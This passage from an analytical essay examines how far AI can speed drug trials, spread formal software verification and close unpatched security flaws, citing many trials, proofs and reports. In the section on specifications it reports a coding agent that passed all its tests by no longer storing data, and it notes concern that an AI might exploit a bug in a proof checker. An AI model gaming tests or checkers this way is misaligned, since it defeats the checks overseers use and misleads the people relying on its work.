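In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He pointed out that it took a year and a half to get the COVID-19 vaccine to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after a vaccine was invented. He also worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval process would not be able to keep up. That is a problem for his own argument about running trials at once, because each trial needs its own volunteers,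 clinics and reviewers.

By November 2026 Amodei sounded more confident. In a video for people considering buying Anthropic's shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. If human testing still takes seven years, AI would have less than three years to find the cures, and nearly all of them would have to work the first time. Amodei's prediction therefore depends on much shorter trials.

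### Can a better design shorten the trials?

Amodei expects shorter trials mainly because most drugs barely work, and a drug with a large effect needs much less evidence. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking.

In Moderna's phase 3 trial, there were 11 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, according to Wikipedia. The groups were about the same size, so if the vaccine had done nothing, each case would have been about equally likely to fall in either one, and such an uneven split would have been almost impossible.

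With two equal groups, the usual 5% standard of statistical significance and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, such a trial needs about nine cases in total for a vaccine that prevents 94% of cases, and more than 200 for one that prevents 36%, like RTS,S. Because the number of cases grows with the number of volunteers and the length of the trial, a better vaccine can be tested with fewer people or in less time. The later stages therefore depend on the design, so the simple formula underestimates what a very good designer could achieve.

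Safety testing is harder to speed up in this way. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious side effect in one person in 10,000. A trial has to vaccinate about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, however well the vaccine prevents infection. Some harms also take time to appear, so before authorising a COVID-19 vaccine, the FDA wanted at least half the trial participants to have been followed for two months after their last dose. A better design could make the side effect rarer, but regulators would still want evidence that it had.

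Fewer failures would save time too. Suppose each attempt at a drug takes five years and one in ten succeeds. A team that makes one attempt at a time would wait 50 years for a success, on average. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the average wait would fall to ten years, although no trial would be shorter. The real gain would be smaller, because companies test many drugs at once and abandon some failures early.

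In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the biologist Ruxandra Teslo objects that people who make this argument confuse a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials now succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, and wait for the drug to act and for side effects to develop. Teslo attributes to Amodei a prediction that trials will take one year, but in the interview Patel suggested that figure, as a supposition. Amodei's essay does mention about a year from start to finish.

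Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Drug tests on rats whose ovaries have been removed predict unusually well what will happen in people. Nearly 84% of phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, against about 58% for all diseases. Despite this success rate, only two new osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

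This is strong evidence that a high success rate is not enough, but weaker evidence against Amodei's point about large effects. Osteoporosis trials have to be so big partly because they must show that a new drug is better than existing treatment, and the improvement may be modest. A trial of a drug that prevented nearly all fractures could show the benefit with far fewer patients, though regulators would still want years of safety data on a drug people might take for decades.

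Teslo also doubts that AI can learn to design drugs that are almost certain to succeed without more trials. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on animals and on cells in dishes, which predict human responses imperfectly. Better predictions require data from early human trials, which take time. In Australia, most such trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders told Teslo that sites there can begin dosing patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States.

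Another way to shorten trials is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. In osteoporosis, researchers can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. An AI could help find such substitutes, called surrogate endpoints, and check how well they predict the real outcome. This is mostly statistics and biology, so a science-only AI might be very good at it. But regulators also have to accept the substitute, and for bone density, persuading them took 12 years. Teslo blames an unclear approval process, a lack of funding, and the need for many companies to agree to share their data.

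## How far have drugs found by AI got towards patients?

By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. One drug was waiting for the agency's decision, although whether AI discovered it was disputed. A few others were in their final trials.

Before a company can apply for approval, it normally takes a drug through three phases of human trials. The FDA gives these typical figures:

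| Phase | People | What it tests | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Whether the drug is safe, and at what dose | Several months |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, and what side effects it has | Several months to 2 years |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than the alternative, and is safe in a larger group | 1 to 4 years |

In phase 1, researchers mostly learn how the molecule behaves in the body, including how long it stays in the blood and how much people can tolerate. Phase 2 is the first serious test of the theory behind the drug. Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein that the designers believe drives the disease. If they are wrong, even a well-made molecule won't help the patient.

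### What counts as "AI-discovered"?

Companies describe a drug as found by AI whether AI identified a new target, designed a molecule for a known target, or only ranked molecules for chemists to test. The FDA's records don't classify drugs by how their makers used AI (IntuitionLabs, *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, 2026), so every count depends on the definition its compiler chose. One analysis presented at a 2026 cancer conference found 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, while an industry tracker listed more than 173 in clinical development.

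Claims to be first have the same problem. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced what it called the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Another company, Generate Biomedicines, had already begun phase 3 trials of an asthma antibody "optimized using AI". Whether Insilico was first depends on whether an antibody optimised in this way counts as a drug driven by generative AI.

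### Rentosertib

Insilico's drug, rentosertib, has one of the strongest claims to have been found by AI, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients live three to four years after diagnosis on average, and existing drugs only slow the damage.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug. A program called PandaOmics ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a treatment target for this disease, ranked first. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme, and chemists made the most promising ones.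 The early versions bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. The team made further changes and had a candidate for development about 18 months after identifying the target. It then tested the drug's safety in a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

This is close to the work that people imagine for a science-only AI, but PandaOmics did use some information about human behaviour. It projected research trends from the dates of papers and grants. Its developers tested it by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted which targets drug companies became interested in afterwards. The trend projection is a rudimentary model of how researchers behave, and a developer with a strict rule against human models might have to remove it.

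Peking Union Medical College Hospital led the next trial, which was phase 2a (a small, early version of phase 2), and reported the results in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025). Researchers at 22 centres randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. After 12 weeks, they measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, each in 14.8% of patients. The hospital said all side effects went away when patients stopped taking the drug.

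These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. Other drugs have produced similar early results. HCPLive (2026) reported that tazarotene improved lung capacity by 99 millilitres relative to placebo in another small trial. Ziritaxestat reached two 52-week trials, in which Maher and his colleagues found that it did not slow the loss of lung capacity.

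Rentosertib now faces the same test. Its phase 3 trial, which gave the first patient a dose in September 2026, will compare it with a placebo for 52 weeks in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reports the company's timetable, which ends with approval in September 2030 if all goes well. Those four years would divide up as follows:

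| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Enrolling all the patients | 26 |
| Treating the last patient | 12 |
| Analysing the results | 1 |
| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | 6 |

More than half the time goes on finding patients, and each centre would enrol about one every four months. Similarly, the phase 2a trial ran from April 2023 to August 2024, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Insilico had chosen China partly because it could enrol patients quickly there, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*.

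Approval is planned for 89 months after the start of phase 2a. Discovery took 18 months, which is at most 17% of the total time, and less if we also count phase 1. By the speed-up formula, discovering rentosertib instantly would have made the whole process only about 1.2 times faster.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is a pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly, inflamed patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals in the immune system. Biologists already knew that TYK2 was a promising target, and Bristol Myers Squibb was ahead with another TYK2 blocker, deucravacitinib, which is now on sale. Nimbus Therapeutics assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how a molecule will bind to a protein. It identified zasocitinib in 2020 and later sold it to the Japanese company Takeda for $4 billion.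 Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda also tested it directly against an older drug, deucravacitinib. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026). Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to zasocitinib blocking TYK2 more selectively and for longer. If so, the improvement came from a better molecule, something computational design ought to be good at producing.

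The FDA is reviewing the application on a faster track, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects a decision in mid-March 2027. That would be about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound, even though the target was familiar, the effect was large and the owner could afford big trials. With a gap of 70% against 12%, a trial of about 30 patients would usually be enough to show that the drug beats a placebo. Takeda's application is based on phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people, as HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) notes. As with vaccines, a large benefit doesn't reduce the number of people needed to find uncommon side effects.

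### Drugs that failed

Discovery was also fast for DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder from Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma. It entered human trials in January 2020, and people often call it the first AI-designed drug to do so. The companies said the exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. Development ended after phase 1, although the drug had seemed safe.

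Verge Genomics used AI to find VRG50635, a possible drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In an early trial, Verge measured neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. Verge had expected the level to fall, but it rose, and the drug missed its main target for effectiveness. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, was safe in a 28-day trial with 91 adults, but it also was not effective enough against either itching or inflammation.

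Recursion dropped three drugs from its clinical programme in May 2025. One was REC-994, for a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. In phase 2, half the patients on the high dose had smaller lesions afterwards, compared with 28% on placebo. Recursion was cutting back its programmes at the time, so this decision is weaker evidence that the biology was wrong than Verge's result is.

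Molecules designed with AI or simulation can also be dangerous. Schrödinger, which specialises in physics-based simulation, stopped developing the cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after it caused two deaths in a phase 1 trial.

### What are the success rates?

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to count successes and failures. It looked at companies built around AI and found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the historical average. Only about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which the researchers considered typical.

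The sample was small. More than 100 companies had put 75 compounds into trials since 2015, but only 24 had phase 1 results and only 10 had phase 2 results. A later review, *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, reports that 21 of the 24 succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of the 10 in phase 2. With so few results, the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The sample also mixed new molecules with old drugs for which AI had found a new use.

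Another review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, explains the pattern by what each phase tests. It says AI is good at producing molecules that behave well in the body, but does not yet much reduce the risk of choosing the wrong target. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* give a less flattering explanation for the phase 1 results, arguing that most AI projects work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If so, the phase 2 results are more disappointing, because drugs with familiar targets ought to do better there too.

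Newer data look similar. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small drug companies' AI projects with similar companies' other projects over the most recent three years. The AI projects had a 75% success rate in phase 1, substantially higher than the other projects, and about the same success rate as the others in phase 2. Too few had finished phase 3 to compare. Most of these projects used AI to design a molecule for an already known target, so we would expect the benefit mainly in phase 1.

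Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimate that AI shortens the early stages of discovery by 30 to 70%, while the chance of approval stays at about 8 to 12%. Too few drugs found by AI have reached a regulator's decision for the approval figure to be a measured success rate. It mostly reflects a lack of evidence that AI has changed the usual odds.

### From one phase to all of them

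To reach patients, a drug has to pass every stage, so its overall chance of success is the product of the separate rates. Historically, about 52% of drugs passed phase 1, 29% of those passed phase 2, 58% of those passed phase 3 and regulators approved 91% of the remainder:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 = 0.08, or 8%.

If we use 85% for phase 1 and 40% for phase 2, in line with Jayatunga and colleagues, the result is about 18%.

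| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 52% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 8% |
| Jayatunga and colleagues' rates | 85% | 40% | 58% | 91% | 18% |
| Better phase 1 only | 85% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 13% |
| Roland's phase 1 rate only | 75% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 11% |

The 18% figure holds only if AI-discovered drugs do as well as other drugs in phase 3 and in review, which nobody yet knows. They must also target a similar mix of diseases, because success rates differ a lot between diseases, and their phase 2 success rate must really be 40%. The plausible range for that rate is 12% to 74%, which would put the overall figure between about 5% and 33%.

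The increase from 8% to 18% also relies on inconsistent phase 2 success rates. Jayatunga and colleagues called 40% an ordinary rate, but the historical calculation uses 29%. If AI drugs do no better than others in phase 2, both calculations should use the same rate, and the chance of success rises by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.3. That would still be valuable. With 29% in both calculations, AI-discovered candidates would have about a 13% chance of success, and a company would need about eight for each approval, compared with six at the 18% rate and thirteen at the historical 8%.

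### Can models replace some of the tests?

Regulators have become more willing to accept evidence from models, mostly in place of animal tests. In 2022, the US Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals before people, so companies can use cell cultures or computer models instead if the FDA finds them adequate. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs, partly by using computer predictions of toxicity. It has also drafted guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications. But animal tests mostly come before or alongside human trials, so replacing them would do little to shorten the 26 months Insilico expects to spend on enrolment.

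One method does reduce the number of patients a trial needs. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency accepted a procedure in which a model predicts, from each patient's condition at the start, how that patient would do on placebo. Statisticians then use the predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients. If the predictions correlate with the actual outcomes at r, the trial needs 1 − r² times as many patients, so a correlation of 0.5 would cut the number by a quarter. Rentosertib's trial would then need 240 patients instead of 320 and, at the same rate of enrolment, would fill up six or seven months sooner. A science-only AI could build such a model, since the model predicts lung capacity and not what patients think. Regulators might still ask for the other 80 patients to learn more about safety.

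### Biology or recruitment?

Most candidates fail because researchers don't know enough about human biology. If every candidate passed phase 1, the overall chance of success would rise from its historical 8% to 15%, and if every candidate passed phase 2 instead, it would rise to 27%. Choosing better targets is a scientific problem, and a science-only AI might eventually be very good at it, but so far there is little sign that AI has made much difference to phase 2 success rates.

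For a drug that works, trial time is the bigger obstacle. Zasocitinib had a known target and a large effect, but it has still taken as long as an ordinary drug. Trials are also getting slower across the industry. Roland reports that development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade, partly because enrolment took longer.

To enrol, someone with a few years to live has to agree to spend a year in a trial and possibly get a placebo, and a doctor usually has to explain why that might be worthwhile. An AI without human models could do little to help with that conversation. But doctors already recruit patients without AI, and more money could reduce some of the delay. If Insilico used twice as many centres and each enrolled patients at the same rate, enrolment would take 13 months instead of 26, though the last patient would still have to take the drug for a year.

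## Why is formally verified software still rare?

Most of the software people rely on has not been formally verified. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, and a computer checks the proof. Drug trials are slow partly because nobody can work out on paper how a body will react to a molecule, but programs are easier to reason about. Formal verification also needs no volunteers or factories, and copying the finished program costs almost nothing, so it ought to suit a science-only AI very well.

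### A proof about sorting

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a routine for sorting numbers is correct. The specification has two parts:

1. No number in the output is smaller than the one before it.
2. Every value occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

A routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first part, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second. The second part must also be worded precisely, because if it required only that the same values appear, a routine that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would count as correct.

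Suppose the routine takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each in its place in a growing list. The programmer first proves that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted and adds only that number. An empty list is already sorted, so the list stays sorted after any number of insertions. This argument covers lists of every length, whereas even ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, too many to test by hand. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of test problems for AI, treats a verified program as the code, the specification and the proof together.

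The proof covers only what the specification states. The specification doesn't mention speed, for example, and this routine is very slow on long lists. If a shop used it to sort orders by surname, it might put the orders from two customers called Smith out of date order, which the shop may have wanted to keep. The proof also assumes that the computer runs the code correctly.

### What people have verified

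The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C code had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Other work had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the verification began in earnest, and the verification exposed another 144.

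CompCert is a compiler that translates C into processor instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. According to AbsInt's *User story*, the proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years. Researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. CompCert translated some programs wrongly because of six bugs in a part that the proof did not cover. Its main developer extended the proof, and Csmith found no wrong translations in the new version in about six years of processor time.

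Csmith exposed one mistake in the CompCert team's assumptions about a processor. Their description of the processor set no limit on the size of a number in a certain instruction, so the compiler sometimes produced numbers that were too big. Another tool caught these before the program could run.

Firefox and Linux use code from HACL*, a library of verified cryptography. According to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), a compiler turns the library's 245,000 lines of verified source code into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. In nine years of use, Bhargavan and his colleagues twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C that help the library run on different machines.

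Amazon's cloud division spent four years rewriting the program that decides whether to allow each request to its services, and proved the new version correct. The new version has been in use since 2024 and runs about a billion times a second. Amazon also employs Leo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean. Lorica (2026) interviewed him about AI and verification in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

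Much other software depends on each of these four programs, so a bug in one can do a lot of damage. It is also unusually clear what they should do. An encryption method has a published mathematical definition, and the C language has an official standard.

### Was proof simply too expensive?

Kleppmann attributes the rarity of verification mainly to cost: for most software, bugs have cost less than proofs. At seL4's rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. Some tools automate part of the work, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that programmers still have to add logical hints, which most never learned to write.

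Cost cannot be the whole explanation. About nine of seL4's 20 person-years went into research and tools that other projects could reuse. The team expected that it could build and verify another kernel in eight person-years, only about twice the estimated effort of building one without a proof. By an industry rule of thumb, conventional certification of seL4 to a high security standard would have cost $87 million, and it would have given less assurance. If price had been the only obstacle, makers of critical systems should have commissioned many more verified kernels after 2009. But the eight-person-year estimate was for an experienced team, and hardly any company had one.

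AI has weakened both obstacles, mostly in 2026. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten leading models on 1,006 programming problems and found that they were far better at writing code alone than at writing it with a specification and proof. The same month, *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) reported that its system had built and verified distributed databases in hours instead of months.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a later and much larger project, the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof, and a researcher occasionally told them what to do next. The proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean.

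Software proofs also grew. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this took a billion lines of proof.

| Proof | Written by | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People | 100,000 | 6 person-years |
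| seL4 | People | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 13 million | 11 days |
| Properties of 123 libraries | Claude | About a billion | A few weeks |

The number of lines is a poor guide to difficulty, because an AI has little reason to be brief, but the times are still remarkable. Proof suits AI because a small, well-understood program checks every step. If the AI makes something up, the checker rejects it and the AI tries again, so people have to trust only the checker. Keles writes that they now consider whether an AI might have exploited a bug in it.

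### Who decides what "correct" means?

Few programs come with a description as short or as uncontroversial as Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on what the theorem meant centuries before anyone proved it. Anthropic could even use a program to confirm that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

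For the 123 libraries, Anthropic avoided this problem by using existing tests. Programmers often check a library by "fuzzing" it, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in these tests. Anthropic didn't have to ask users what they wanted, because almost nobody wants a crash. The method found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But an image library that passes could still produce the wrong output, such as upside-down pictures.

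A more ambitious specification can have holes too. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes how ten AI agents built lean-zip, a verified program for compressing files. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, explains the property it has to satisfy: anyone who compresses a file and then decompresses it must get the original back. In symbols,

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

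A program that did nothing would satisfy this equation but save no space. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed all its tests.

Kleppmann predicted that writing specifications would become the hard part once AI could write proofs. He thought AI could help by translating between ordinary and formal language, and considered the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable, but later results are less reassuring. *SWE-Proof* (2026) added formal verification to 500 real programming tasks and found that writing the specification was the main unsolved problem. Of the specifications that models wrote, 92% failed an audit when the model had failed the task, and 51% failed even when it had succeeded. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) adds that a model may be good at writing specifications, and at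 writing code for specifications that people supply, without being good at doing both steps together.

People who verify software for a living report the same difficulty. When the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise a piece of mathematics, its staff spent most of their time making the definitions clear enough for a person to check (*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also say that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Their employer sells help with specifications and models, but their account agrees with the benchmark results.

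Some software may never have a complete specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine should do, but they have no formula for making a seat comfortable.

### Keeping the proof up to date

Software changes constantly, and a proof about one version may not hold for the next. The seL4 team found that the work of updating their proof depended on what they changed. One small new feature took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work, or 17% of the original effort.

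seL4's proofs are still catching up with its hardware. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, announced that it had proved the kernel keeps applications' information confidential on AArch64, the 64-bit design used in most phones. This came 17 years after the original proof, which was for an older type of processor.

AI should make verified software much easier to maintain. Bhargavan's team already rechecks its proofs whenever someone changes the code, and an AI could repair the ones that break. If the intended behaviour has also changed, someone still has to revise the specification and make sure it is right.

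### Connections to unverified code

Verified code usually has to work with unverified code, and bugs concentrate where the two meet. Bhargavan also works on libcrux, a newer cryptography library, and admits introducing a bug into an unverified part of it that only some machines use. He says nobody has yet found a bug in the verified parts. A week earlier, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) had argued that it matters little to users which layer of the library a bug was in, since they got wrong results either way. Both points are right, because the proof held for the code it covered, but users depend on the whole library, and that failed.

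One way to shrink the unverified part is to prove things about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. A bug in the compiler then doesn't matter, because the proof applies to whatever the compiler produced. Anthropic did this for the 123 libraries, but only for programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and the RISC-V processor design. Most servers and laptops use other designs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what he believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. AI has therefore weakened this obstacle too, though software on real machines still depends on a lot of unverified code.

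### Would buyers pay for it?

Buyers cannot see the bugs that a proof has prevented. Few can read a specification, so they can't easily tell a strong guarantee from a trivial one. Keles argues that this problem is getting worse. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and others reviewed their work. He estimates that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. He wants people to drop that phrase and state which properties they have proved.

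Sellers also have little reason to pay for proofs if someone else bears the cost of bugs. Kleppmann suggests that this is part of the explanation, since users usually suffer more from a bug than the developer does. Let B be the expected cost of the bugs that a proof would prevent, s the share of that cost that falls on the developer, and V the cost of verification. A developer who cares only about money will verify the program if

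sB > V.

Suppose the bugs would cost $10 million, and the developer would bear a tenth of that. Verification for $3 million would benefit society overall but lose the developer money. If AI cuts the price to $300,000, the developer gains too, even though the law has not changed. Cheaper proofs can therefore partly offset weak liability. But V also includes the cost of writing the specification and putting the new program into service. If those costs exceed $1 million, the developer would lose money even if the proofs were free.

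Governments could increase software makers' liability for defects. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that extends liability for defective products to software, though it protects individuals, not businesses.

### Has production use grown?

Kleppmann forecast in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, and that culture would soon hold it back more than technology would. Keles wrote eleven months later that verification had gone mainstream. His evidence is mostly new companies, large proofs, and interest from people who lead popular programming tools. This is good evidence of activity, but it does not show how much verified software people are running.

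The clearest new case of production use, which did not involve AI, came in March 2026, when the CompCert compiler became part of the approved process for building critical software for ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. For the first time, developers of such software could count their use of CompCert as evidence towards certification. The approval came 18 years after CompCert's first public release, and the compiler's developers called it "a huge effort". Other industries had started using CompCert earlier. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* reports that the engine maker MTU got CompCert approved for a nuclear project in 2017, and that using the compiler reduced development time and costs.

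AI-written proofs are much newer, and most do not yet directly cover the software people use. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof applies to a test program for one-to-one messaging, not to all of Signal's code library. The proof is impressive, but it came out less than a month ago, so it is too recent to show much about how fast companies will adopt such work.

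*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines of code and making a concrete plan to get people to adopt the results. Without such a plan, a verified replacement could easily end up as a research project that nobody installs.

### What a science-only AI could do

Premise 4 of the argument against science-only AI is that an AI without models of humans cannot help with the steps between a design and a changed outcome. This looks false for proof, because whether a library can crash does not depend on how anyone thinks or feels. Compiled code may suit such an AI especially well, because it lacks the comments that programmers write for each other. But the recent proofs all came from general-purpose models trained on human writing, so they don't show that an AI trained without it would do equally well.

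A science-only AI could draw some specifications from a published standard or an existing program. Amazon's new program had to behave like the old one, so the old code largely settled what "correct" meant. But if a hospital wants new software for prescriptions, someone has to ask doctors and nurses what should happen when two prescriptions conflict, and they may disagree or never have thought about it. An AI that understands people could help with those conversations. People can still hold them without AI, as they do now, but then the specification will take much longer than the proof.

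Premise 4 is most plausible for the last step, when an organisation has to replace a running system. Managers have to accept the cost, the risk of disruption and the need to retrain staff, all to prevent failures they may never have experienced. Verifying existing code may not require a replacement. Anthropic found that some libraries needed no changes, but those proofs did not directly make anyone safer, because the code was already free of the bugs in question. Where Claude found bugs and wrote patches, users are protected only once they install the corrected version.

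## Why do available security and biosecurity fixes go unused?

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Verifying a program may still require a new proof, but applying a released patch requires no further discovery and may take only minutes. If a lack of discoveries were the main obstacle to better security, organisations would install patches almost as soon as they appeared.

### How long do known flaws stay open?

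The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, which makes them the most urgent to fix. Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches, found that the 13,000 organisations it studied had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations may have fixed some of the remaining 74% later.

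Attackers have taken advantage of these delays. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that they exploited software flaws in 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed. They used stolen passwords, previously their most common way of getting in, in 13%. Organisations are only slightly better at patching the equipment that connects them to the internet. They fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in that equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, which covers an earlier edition of Verizon's report.

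Some software flaws stay unpatched for years after a fix is available. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. A patch was available almost at once, but many organisations didn't know they had Log4j, because it came inside products they had bought. In July 2022, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Two years after the flaw became public, the security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications and found that 2.8% still had it. Another 32% used a much older version of Log4j, which had other flaws and had not been supported by its maintainers since 2015.

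Old software causes the same problem on a larger scale. In March 2026, Shadowserver (2026), a nonprofit that scans the internet for insecure systems, counted over 511,000 copies of Microsoft's web server past the end of normal support. About 227,000 of them were also past the end of Microsoft's extended security updates. Newer versions have existed for years, but somebody has to pay for the upgrade and take responsibility if it goes wrong.

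Waiting to install a patch can also be sensible for an organisation, since updates sometimes break things. Suppose a hospital can install a patch now or wait a month for planned maintenance. Its managers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that attackers will use the flaw during that month, which would cost the hospital $2 million, so waiting has an expected cost of $2,000. Installing the patch in a hurry has a 1% chance of causing a breakdown that costs $300,000, an expected cost of $3,000, so the hospital expects to save money by waiting. But if the attack would also cost patients $5 million, because thieves would have their records, the expected cost of waiting is $7,000 for the hospital and its patients together.

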